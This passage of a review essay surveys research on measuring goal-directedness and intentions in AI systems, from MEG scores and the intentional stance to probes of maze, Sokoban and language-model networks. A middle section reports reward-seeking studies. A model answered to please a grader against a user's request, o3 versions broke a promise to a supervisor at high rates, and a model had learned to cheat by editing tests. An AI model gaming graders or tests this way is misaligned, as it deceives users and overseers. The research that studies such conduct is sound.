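They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict depends on whether the mouse counts as "affecting" its utility, since its choices lead through different states to the same end. But every policy has the same expected utility, so the score is zero however one describes the route. The mouse might still be running left because it wrongly believes only the left-hand path leads to the black hole, in which case it could well intend to get there.

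Poor ability lowers scores too. Suppose a mouse with a weak sense of smell always goes where it thinks the cheese is, but is right only 60 per cent of the time. If the investigator treats the true position of the cheese as what the mouse observes, the mouse scores 0.02 nats, about 3 per cent of the maximum. If the investigator instead treats the smell that reaches the mouse's brain as what it observes, the mouse scores the maximum of 0.69 nats, because it always does the best thing given what it smells. MEG can therefore distinguish a mouse with a weak sense of smell from one that is indifferent to the cheese only if the investigator knows what the mouse can smell.

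### Separating willingness from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make allowance for ability in a more general way. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they criticise earlier measures, including MEG, for mixing this up with task performance. Their score is

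(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its capabilities − random performance).

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. On average, two blocks chosen at random would make a tower 15 cm high, and the two tallest would make one 17 cm high. If a model can measure the blocks well enough to average 16.6 cm but its towers average only 16.2 cm, its score is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. A model that could do no better than 16.2 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

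It is difficult to find out what a model could do if it tried, so Everitt and colleagues split each task into smaller ones and tested those separately. In the tower task, a model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. For an 8 cm block this is 0.8 cm, and averaging sixteen measurements would reduce it to 0.2 cm. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of the whole task with errors of that size to predict how well the model should do.

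They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. One task was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. Another also required building the towers, with a 20 per cent chance that any action would go wrong and a 20 per cent chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. A combined task also required measuring the blocks.

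No model appeared to use its abilities fully when gathering information. Each measured every block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when estimating a height was the whole task. In one run, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Three readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements but would proceed "for now", and it built a suboptimal tower.

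The results also separate willingness from ability, as the definition was meant to do. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the others when they also had to decide what to build, so they received lower scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly on that larger task even though neither did it perfectly. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but nowhere near the level its measuring ability would have allowed. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the study is now more useful for its method than for its rankings.

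Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach might deal with the stone and the black hole. In both cases, a system using its abilities fully would achieve no more than it would by behaving randomly, so the formula divides zero by zero and the score is undefined. An undefined score is better than a misleading zero, but it still doesn't show whether the paralysed person wants to cross the room.

The method assumes that models put more effort into small tasks than into large ones. If a model put as little effort into measuring a single block as into a large task, the researchers would mistake its low effort for a lack of ability and give it a score of 1. They argue that the drop in measurements supports their assumption, because the longer text in the larger tasks does not explain it. A model might also fail to see how the small tasks fit together, which would be a weakness in planning rather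 than effort, but the researchers' reading of the logs suggests that this was rare.

Since the score still comes only from behaviour, the same-policy argument applies to it. A table that copied a model's moves in every large and small task would get the same score as the model. The measure also covers only the goal given in the prompt. Developers often train models to finish quickly and answer briefly, and a model that pursued speed as well as height would stop measuring early. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark that it should probably measure again could have come from a system that pursued its goal only weakly, or from one that was also pursuing another goal.

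## Whether behaviour can show which goal a system has

The doubt about which goal Gemini 1.5 Pro was pursuing applies to any claim about what a system intends. Intentions are specific, so someone can intend to buy cheese without intending to buy milk. Even if behaviour could show that a mouse intends something, it would still have to show whether the mouse intends to get the cheese, fill its stomach or reach the left-hand side of the grid.

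### Wanting to do whatever one does

Suppose a mouse turns left on every trial, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time, which is no better than chance, so its MEG score for wanting cheese is zero. But if the investigator chooses a utility function that rewards turning left, the mouse's score is 0.69, the maximum. An investigator can find a utility function that gives the maximum score to any deterministic policy, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

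Their own remedy is to let utility depend only on certain effects of the actions. If the only effect that counts is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse that always turns left scores zero. If the mouse's final position also counts, the score goes back up to 0.69, because the position shows which way the mouse turned. That score may be right, since a mouse might like the left-hand side. But the investigator has to decide which effects to include, and a policy aimed at an effect they left out may get a misleadingly low score.

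The investigator also has to decide how finely to describe each effect. Suppose a mouse can go to any of four squares, two on the left and two on the right, and always goes to the top left one. Measured against the goal of reaching the left side, the least committed policy picks each left square half the time, and the mouse scores ln 4 − ln 2, or 0.69. Measured against the goal of reaching the top left square, the mouse scores ln 4, or 1.39. MEG gives the highest score to the narrowest goal that fits the behaviour, as it did in CliffWorld, because a narrower goal is harder to achieve by accident.

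The other remedy, which Orseau and colleagues use, is to penalise complicated goals. If a mouse makes a thousand moves with no pattern, the goal of making exactly those moves takes about a thousand bits to write down, which is as long as the record of the moves. The penalty works less well when the behaviour is simple, because "it wants to turn left" is as short as "it turns left". It also depends on the language in which the observer writes the goals. "Get the cheese" is short in a language with a word for cheese but very long in one that can only describe molecules. The choice of language matters less as the record gets longer, but a few trials with a mouse produce only a short record.

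### This cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the question "does the mouse want the cheese?" is less clear than it looks. The mouse might want this particular piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now, to claim it now and eat it later, or to stop anyone else from eating it. They argue more generally that if a list of statements describes a goal, adding another statement describes a slightly different goal, and that it is hard to give a general way to tell which of the two a system has. A tennis player, for example, might be trying to win the match or to win it by a certain margin.

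A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues makes part of this problem precise. If the mouse's moves can affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, its score for the cheese must be at least as high as its score for an end to hunger. In the simple grid, the two scores are identical. This is because a mouse that wants to stop being hungry will pursue the cheese just as steadily as one that wants cheese for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues consider this an advantage, since an investigator can find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for distant effects. But it also means that the score cannot distinguish a goal from a step towards it.

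Experiments can answer many of these questions. If the mouse is full and still runs for the cheese, it probably wasn't running to end its hunger, though it may have been acting out of habit, like the well-practised rats that kept pressing a lever for pellets they disliked. If the experimenter swaps the cheese for another piece and the mouse doesn't care, it didn't want that particular piece. Each experiment answers one question and leaves others open, so no finite series could answer them all.

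Such ambiguities are partly why Rajcic and Søgaard deny that goal-directedness is an objective measure. In their view, several interpretations of the same system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They don't object to using the scores as practical tools in suitable settings, but would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations with many agents.

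Dennett is still right that observers don't decide how well an interpretation works, since nobody chooses whether the mouse chases the replacement cheese. But the argument from ambiguity does show that the situations in which someone has observed a system's behaviour, or could confidently predict it, limit how precisely that behaviour determines a goal.

### When beliefs can vary too

MacDermott and colleagues fix the causal model before they compare goals, so their method can't represent a mouse that is wrong about how the grid works. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, let the beliefs vary as well as the goal. They imagine a theorist who knows a system's complete policy, including what it would do after any series of inputs. The theorist then invents an environment, called a teleo-environment, that receives the system's actions, returns sensations,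 and may register a success at each step. The system can't observe these successes. If no other policy would be more likely to achieve at least one success there, the theorist may treat the system as believing that it lives in that environment and wanting that success.

The invented environment doesn't have to resemble the real one, because beliefs can be false. A mouse that always turns left might want cheese and believe it is always on the left. It might equally hate cheese and believe it is always on the right. Or it might believe that a single right turn would permanently ruin its chances of getting what it wants.

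The last interpretation is the basis of a general theorem. For any deterministic policy, one can construct an environment in which any departure from the policy makes success permanently impossible, so that policy is the only optimal one. Policies that involve chance are never the only optimal ones, but they are optimal in an environment where success doesn't depend on what the system does. So every system, including a thermostat or a stone, behaves like a rational agent with some beliefs and some goal.

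This undermines the remedy of leaving a system's actions out of its utility function. Even if the investigator insists that the mouse can only want cheese, we can still explain any series of turns by supposing that the mouse believes exactly those turns will produce cheese, which makes the belief trivial instead of the goal. McGregor and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Hausman for the underlying point that choices reveal what someone prefers only if we know what they believe, and reveal what they believe only if we know something about what they prefer.

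Their work on how beliefs change over time gives a less obvious example. Suppose a mouse needs only one success. Its first move succeeds nine times in ten, but the mouse can't tell whether it worked. Turning left next would bring a second success if the first move worked, and turning right would bring a first success if it failed. The mouse should turn right, because its next move matters only in the unlikely case that the first one failed. An observer who didn't know that one success was enough would conclude that the mouse was confident it had failed.

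In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor and colleagues call their theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour. They therefore doubt that Orseau and colleagues' project can succeed in principle, since it assumes that agents and non-agents form separate, well-defined classes.

The theorem shows that an interpretation always exists, but not that it is useful. Dennett would reject the claim that a mouse believes in exactly its own moves for the same reason he rejected the claim that a lectern wants to stay put. McGregor and colleagues agree that such an interpretation would rarely if ever be useful. They consider their framework's inability to rank interpretations a limitation, and suspect that the solution involves the limits on a system's memory and computing power. Until someone works this out, any ranking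 has to come from a preference for short descriptions or from assumptions about what the system knows.

Another way to narrow the choice is to interpret a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, treat each state of a machine as standing for a set of beliefs. When an input changes the machine's state, the new state must stand for the previous beliefs updated by Bayes' rule, and the machine must act optimally given its beliefs. These requirements exclude many interpretations, but they test only whether the beliefs are consistent, not whether they are true. Even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences a hidden world.

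### Why a score changes with the situation

A goal can also fit well because the investigator has observed the system only in situations where several goals would lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the grid contains a lamp as well as the cheese, and a mouse that can see both always goes to the lamp. The following table gives the mouse's MEG scores, which depend on how often the lamp and the cheese are on the same side.

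| Lamp on the same side as the cheese | Score for reaching the lamp | Score for getting the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Four times in five | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0.69 | 0 |
| Never | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The mouse's policy is the same in every row. In the first row, nobody could tell from its behaviour which of the two it was after, much as nobody could tell whether the program in the original CoinRun levels was after the coin or the end of the level. In the last row, the score for the cheese is high because the mouse misses it every time, and MEG does not distinguish reliable failure from reliable success.

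The lamp is the only goal that fits all four rows without a change of sign. This suggests choosing situations in which rival goals would lead to different moves, instead of waiting for them to arise.

### Choosing the experiments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y, which lies on one of the shortest paths. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to y when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, then y is worth something to it, and the distances indicate how much.

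An experimenter with complete control over where each action leads can provably work out the whole reward function. In a grid of squares, the experimenter first makes the agent choose between staying in one square and moving to another, for many pairs of squares at once. Each round eliminates half the candidates for the best square, and the same method finds the worst. In every other square, the agent then has to choose between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads permanently to either the best square or the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30 per cent chance of ending in the worst square, the value of its current square is 70 per cent of the way from the worst value to the best. The experimenter repeatedly adjusts the odds to find the point of indifference for all the squares together. For a grid of 100 squares, about 21 experiments would give every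 value to within one per cent.

Real experimenters have less control over the environment. Amin and Singh simulated one who could only build walls in a 10 by 10 grid, where one square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the methods they tried got the value of some square wrong by more than 5. They learned much more by choosing each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, and notes that most earlier work was aimed only at imitating behaviour in the given environments.

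Amin and Singh's result is a good answer to the claim that behaviour never identifies a goal, but it depends on strong assumptions. The agent must behave optimally in every environment, so it must know how each new one works. This rules out the false beliefs that McGregor and colleagues allow. The experimenter's list of squares must also distinguish everything the agent cares about. If it doesn't distinguish a square with cheddar from one with brie, no experiment using that list will show which cheese the mouse prefers.

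Finally, the experimenter must assume that the agent wants something. An agent that is indifferent to everything may behave in any way, including the way an agent that wants cheese would. No number of experiments can rule out this indifference, so Amin and Singh allow their method to give any answer when the agent has no preferences. An experimenter can therefore use the method to identify the goal of an agent assumed to have one, but not to test that assumption.

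### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider the opposite case. Their observer knows what an AI is trying to maximise and can see the results of each of its possible decisions in one environment. They assume that the AI predicts those results correctly and chooses whatever it expects to be best. The observer then tries to predict what the AI will do in a new environment.

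In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Treatment A works for 40 per cent of patients and treatment B for 60 per cent, so the AI chooses B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and the AI must then treat patients whose blood pressure is fixed by another drug. On one model of the disease, B would work for 80 per cent of these patients and A for 20 per cent. On another, A would work for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. Both models fit all the observations exactly, including how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. The AI could have learned either model, so nobody can tell from its past behaviour which treatment it will choose for these patients.

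The behaviour still narrows the range of advantages that the AI could see in B. Without any observations, that advantage, measured as a difference in the probability of success, could be anything from −1 to 1. With them, it must be between −0.4 and 0.8. In other cases the range lies entirely on one side of zero, so the observer can be sure which treatment the AI will avoid. The range tends to be narrower if the new condition was already common in the old environment, or if the observer has seen the AI in several environments. But if the AI learns that something has changed without learning what, its past behaviour does not narrow the range at all.

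One of their theorems is about the intention to be fair. They say that an AI "intends" to be fair if, according to its own model of the world, a person's outcome would have been just as good had the person belonged to a different group. They prove that no behaviour could show that an AI lacks this intention, or that it comes close to having it. The definition is demanding because it depends on what would have happened to the same person, which nobody can observe. But people often have such comparisons in mind when they accuse someone of discrimination.

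The predictions become less precise if the goal is uncertain too. The medical AI might have learned to pursue its own idea of health, which only roughly matches the test result its designers use. If a good test result meant health by the AI's standard at least 90 per cent of the time, the range would widen to between −0.64 and 0.82. If nobody knew how the two were related, the range would go back to between −1 and 1.

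### Changing what a model believes

If behaviour reveals a system's goal only when its beliefs are known, an experimenter could try to set those beliefs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) do this with language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores each answer. A model might learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model will behave the same way either way.

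A model's written reasoning sometimes shows which goal it is pursuing. In one trial, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. However, models can act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and their written reasoning often doesn't match what they do.

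Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs and watched for changes in behaviour. They trained the models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that presented the new belief as fact. These documents described what the grader rewarded but never how an AI behaved, so the models had no behaviour to copy. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not have been reliable, because a model might disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested. Ward and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4 had a similar weakness, since the sentence that guaranteed an outcome could also change how GPT-4 understood the request.

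Changing one of a model's beliefs was not enough to show which goal it had, because the model could infer other beliefs from the new one. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned from the documents that European law preferred a certain style of code, it concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. In the same way, a model that learned what the grader wanted might assume that users wanted it too.

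The researchers solved this by giving the grader and users opposite preferences. They made one copy of a model believe that the grader preferred style A and users preferred style B, and made a second copy believe the reverse. They then measured how much more often the first copy used style A than the second did. This difference is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows users.

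The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, which had the weakest effect of the three. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the check less convincing.

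They then tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at improving its abilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it could finish the job only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
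|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The later versions also sided more with the grader on questions of coding style, but the results for conflicts between other authorities stayed about the same. In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

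This is strong evidence that the late version of o3 was following the grader's wishes in these tasks, because the rival explanation predicts the opposite result. But the evidence on how training changes models comes from a single run, and the tasks were mostly short. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways, although this would not easily explain why the late version changed so much more than the early one.

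The method compares only the authorities that the researchers thought to include, so something else might influence the model more than any of them. It also cannot show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes. It might help to compare how the model behaves when it believes approval protects it from being changed and when it believes approval doesn't, but this would leave open why the model wants to avoid being changed.

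### Whether human intentions are more definite

People's intentions also leave a lot open. Someone who goes out to buy cheese may not have decided what kind, and certainly hasn't decided which piece on the shelf. Bratman's theory allows for this, since plans start out partial and people fill them in as they go.

A vague intention is different from an intention that an observer can't identify. If the shopping list has only "cheese" on it, any cheese will do, and there is nothing more to find out. A detective who sees the shopper buy cheddar doesn't know whether the list has "cheese", "cheddar" or "something for sandwiches" on it. If intentions are inner states, there is a right answer, though the detective may never discover it. Dennett would say that if two interpretations predicted everything the shopper would ever do equally well, there would be no further fact about which was right.

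The detective could ask the shopper, which isn't possible with a mouse. People's answers are usually good evidence, but not always. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a therapist who explains to a client that she is really looking for recognition. If the therapist is right, the client's account of her goal was wrong or incomplete, and the therapist worked out a better one largely from what the client did and said.

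Another example is an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star who learns from an astronomer that she is on her way to Venus. The two are the same planet, so her course is the same whichever she intends to reach. A change of belief could still distinguish the two intentions, as it did for the grader and the developers. Suppose someone convinced her that Venus was in another part of the sky. She would change course if she intended to reach Venus, and keep going if she intended to reach the Evening Star.

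Even this test would not reveal some differences in content. McGregor and colleagues give the example of a jar of seven biscuits. Someone can believe that it holds seven without believing that it holds a number whose square is 49. Likewise, one person might intend to leave seven biscuits, and another to leave a number whose square is 49. Nobody who can do the arithmetic would believe that one could happen without the other, so the only visible difference might be that the second person takes a little longer to count out the biscuits.

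## What has been found inside neural networks

With a good enough brain scanner, an experimenter could tell from either mouse's brain which side the cheese is on. The mouse that represents getting the cheese as a goal has to know the side. The mouse with only a smell reflex has no such goal, but some signal in its nervous system must still differ between left and right for it to turn toward the cheese. So finding information about a goal inside a system does not show that the system represents that goal.

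Researchers who study neural networks have the same problem, but much better access. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers can record every activation, and can change some to see what the network does next. To find out what information the activations contain, they often train a probe, a small model trained to predict one thing, such as the position of the cheese, from the activations alone.

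A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the information and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The best evidence that a network represents a goal would be an internal state that researchers could change to make the network pursue a different goal by any available route.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use Othello-GPT to illustrate the difference between information a network contains and information it uses. This language model was trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A probe of its activations got the contents of a square wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. But the activations might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from that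 list. To check, researchers edited the activations so that, according to the probe, a square held a different piece. The model's moves changed to suit the edited board, even when they were illegal on the real one, so it had been using the information. Still, a representation of the board does not include a goal.

### A language model in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied the behaviour and internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025 with weights anyone can download. They gave the model each grid as text, with one symbol per square, and asked it for one move at a time. The grids had sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares and ranged from open floor to mazes. The researchers generated ten random grids for each combination of size and obstacles and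 ran the model ten times in each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs.

A path-finding program computed the optimal moves for comparison. The model chose an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent in the largest. It always moved optimally when there were no obstacles, and did so 66.6 per cent of the time in the mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a habit such as going up and to the right.

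The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were optimal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Fewer than 3 per cent of its moves were non-optimal, so the key's effect was weak. The effect was stronger in grids with two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of those runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in identical grids without a key.

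Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The model may also have been following an instruction in the prompt that it must pick up the key before it could open a door. The prompt included this instruction even when the grid had no door. Finding out whether the model represented the key as something to get would require looking inside it, but the study's probes covered only the model's own position, the goal, walls and open floor.

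### What the probes found

The probes read the activations just before the model began to reason about its move and again just after it finished. For each square, a probe took some activations and the square's coordinates and predicted what was there. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, identified 39.1 per cent of squares correctly in the 11 by 11 grids, while a probe made from a small neural network identified 75.7 per cent. The difference suggests that the model encodes the grid in a complicated way, but a more powerful probe can also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

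The decoded map was blurred. The neural network found between 83 and 99 per cent of goal squares, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best prediction was on average less than two steps from the goal, even in the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls.

Other probes tried to read the distance to the goal and the model's next ten moves. The following table gives the main results.

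| What the probe tried to read | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% right | 60% right |
| Distance to the goal | 3.16 steps out on average | 2.67 steps out on average |
| Next move | 41.5% right | 66.5% right |
| Number of moves to come | 15.7% exactly right | 18.9% exactly right |

Reasoning seems to replace a rough map with a decision about the next step. The probe could read longer plans more easily before the model reasoned than afterwards. Before reasoning, it got the next five moves all correct in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. The probe had to predict all ten moves at once, so it could not use its earlier guesses to make the later ones more plausible. But beating random guessing does not show that the model had planned five moves ahead. If the activations showed only that the goal was far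 to the right, a probe could answer "right" five times and often be correct, even if the model had planned nothing beyond its next move.

If the model chooses its moves using its rough map, some moves that are wrong in the real grid should be right on the decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of them were. Arghal and colleagues infer that a substantial share of the model's failures came from a poor map and not from weak pursuit of the goal. This is a good way to separate the two causes, but the evidence is mixed. Averaged over the five sizes, 86.9 per cent of all moves were optimal in the real grid and 82.5 per cent were optimal on the decoded map, so the real grid predicted the model's moves better.

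The researchers suspect that this is because they took only the most likely position for the goal and for the model, which discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the real grid did. However, each extra candidate makes more of the four possible moves count as optimal.

The researchers also recorded the model's activations in one grid and copied them into the model while it processed another, where the goal or the model's own position was different. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, while copying every layer always did. But copying every layer for the squares of the grid is much like showing the model the other grid, and copying every layer just before its answer is much like giving it the other answer. The study therefore does not establish that the model uses the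 map the probes decoded to choose its moves, and the researchers describe that causal link as an open problem.

### What the labels mean

If the prompt had told the model to avoid the square marked G, the model would still have needed to represent G's location, so the probe would probably have found G just as easily. The researchers supplied the label "goal". To find a state that represents G as something to reach, they would have to change the model's target and see whether the probe's reading changes too.

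*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* proposes this kind of test for preferences. A probe that predicts which tasks a model will choose may only have learned to recognise maths problems, which the model often chooses. If a new context makes other tasks more attractive, that probe will predict the model's choices less accurately, while a probe that detects how the model values tasks would change its predictions along with those choices.

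Labels are also the weak point of a classifier that Xu and Rivera proposed in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). The classifier is trained to distinguish policies chosen at random from policies that do well on a reward function, usually one that gives a reward in only a few situations. Its confidence that a new policy came from a reward function is its score for goal-directedness. This requires much less computation than MEG. But the classifier has only learned to recognise policies produced by one procedure, and it would have learned something else from a different choice of reward functions. Its only inputs are policies, so the same-policy argument also applies to it.

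### Moving the target in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), came closer to altering a goal. They studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner during training. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven groups of activations, each arranged like a coarse map of the maze, that track where the cheese is. Raising one activation on such a map could send the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, even though there was no cheese there. Their control was only partial, and some places were harder to send the mouse to than others.

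The mouse found its way around whatever walls were in its way, so the same altered activation led to different movements in different mazes. That comes close to what Zina Ward requires of a directive representation. But an experimenter could also fool the mouse that follows smells by reflex, by releasing a false smell on its left. So the altered activation might mean "the cheese is here" rather than "go here".

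If a network always goes to wherever the cheese seems to be, there may be no difference between representing where the cheese is and directing the network to go there. Millikan thought that simple signals often both inform and direct, as when a hen's call tells her chicks that there is food and brings them to it. Separating the two functions would require a network that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes avoids it.

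### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban. In this game the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Unlike AlphaGo, the network has no built-in search and no explicit model of the game, but it does better when it has extra time to compute, as a planner would. Some other mechanism could produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

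Their probes were trained to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the next box would leave it. Each probe had only 160 parameters and took as input the activations for a single square. The probes did far better than others given the board itself, so they probably were not computing the moves themselves. Arghal and colleagues could not rule this out as confidently for their larger probes.

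When the researchers drew the decoded directions on the board, they usually formed paths from boxes to targets. As the network computed, the paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one example, a short route appeared first, then a longer one replaced it because the short one was blocked. Bush and colleagues could also get the player to carry out a different plan by altering the one inside the network.

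This shows that a network can play without any explicit search and still carry out something like a search in its activations. The work on AlphaGo's policy network and the chess network had left that question open. The case for planning here is strong because the researchers decoded the plan, watched it develop and then changed it.

However, they changed how the boxes would reach the targets, not the network's aim of getting them there. The probes were not used to look for a separate state that represents this outcome. Such a state may not exist, because a network whose aim never changes can have the aim built into the way it makes plans, like the mouse whose two-row table has no switch for choosing another goal.

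Taufeeque and colleagues, in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (2025), found that a similar network's internal plan predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the player sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute. A measure based on optimal moves would count the circling as a failure of goal-directedness, even though it helps the network solve the puzzle.

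### Planned rhymes

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. They built a simplified copy of the model from more interpretable parts, called features, and traced how these combined to produce each word. When they gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have improvised word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it might have chosen the rhyme first and written towards it.

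The philosopher Iwan Williams describes the result in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* A feature for "rabbit" became active before the second line began, and it influenced both the last word of that line and the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model became unlikely to end the line with "rabbit", and in Anthropic's published example it ended with "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

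This is better evidence of a represented goal than the map of the cheese, because the prompt contained no rabbit for the feature to record. An association between carrots and rabbits might explain why the feature became active, but it would not explain why the rest of the line changed to lead up to whichever word the researchers chose. The main limitation is that a couplet is a very small project, which the model finishes within a few words.

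Other states seem to set a whole task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues gave models short lists of examples, such as "arrive:depart, small:big, common:", which a model should complete with "rare". From the models' activations they calculated a function vector, a list of numbers that represents the task of finding opposites. When they added this vector to the activations of a model given a single word and no examples, the model produced the word's opposite.

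The vector may be less general than it looks. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and from multiple-choice questions, and found that the vectors from the two formats had almost nothing in common. The vector that drives the model's behaviour may therefore encode something closer to "find the opposite in this format" than to "find the opposite". Opiełka and colleagues also identified other vectors that change less with the format.

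Researchers who find an intention represented inside a language model also have to check whose intention it is. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) examines models that respond to the literal words of a message and miss what the user wanted. A probe could read the user's purpose from the activations several layers before it began to affect the output. The models did not act on that purpose by default, but they did when the researchers adjusted the activations. This purpose was the user's, and a model can represent a user's purpose without sharing it.

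### Asking a model what it intended

Anscombe's pumper knows what he is doing without watching himself. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether the company's models have similar knowledge. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply, as if the model had written it, and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. Usually the model apologised and called the word an accident. But if the researchers had also injected the concept of that word into the model's earlier activations, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for having written it.

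The answer therefore depended partly on the model's earlier internal state, not only on how odd the word looked. This is some evidence that models retain usable information about what they were about to write. But the ability is unreliable. In a related experiment, the best model detected an injected concept only about 20% of the time.

The experiment also shows how such a report can be wrong. The model accepted the word as intended, though it had never chosen it. Its report did not distinguish between having a concept in mind just before a word appears and having decided to write the word.

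### Five marks of intention

Williams compares the features behind the rhymes and the function vectors with human intentions, using five marks that draw heavily on Bratman's work.

| Mark | What it means in people | How the models' states compare |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | An intention's job is to make the world fit it | They cause matching outputs, but it is disputed whether this is their job |
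| Distance in time | People can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years | They can concern words some way ahead |
| Abstraction | Someone can intend to get a well-paid job without having any particular job in mind | They can stand for a whole task |
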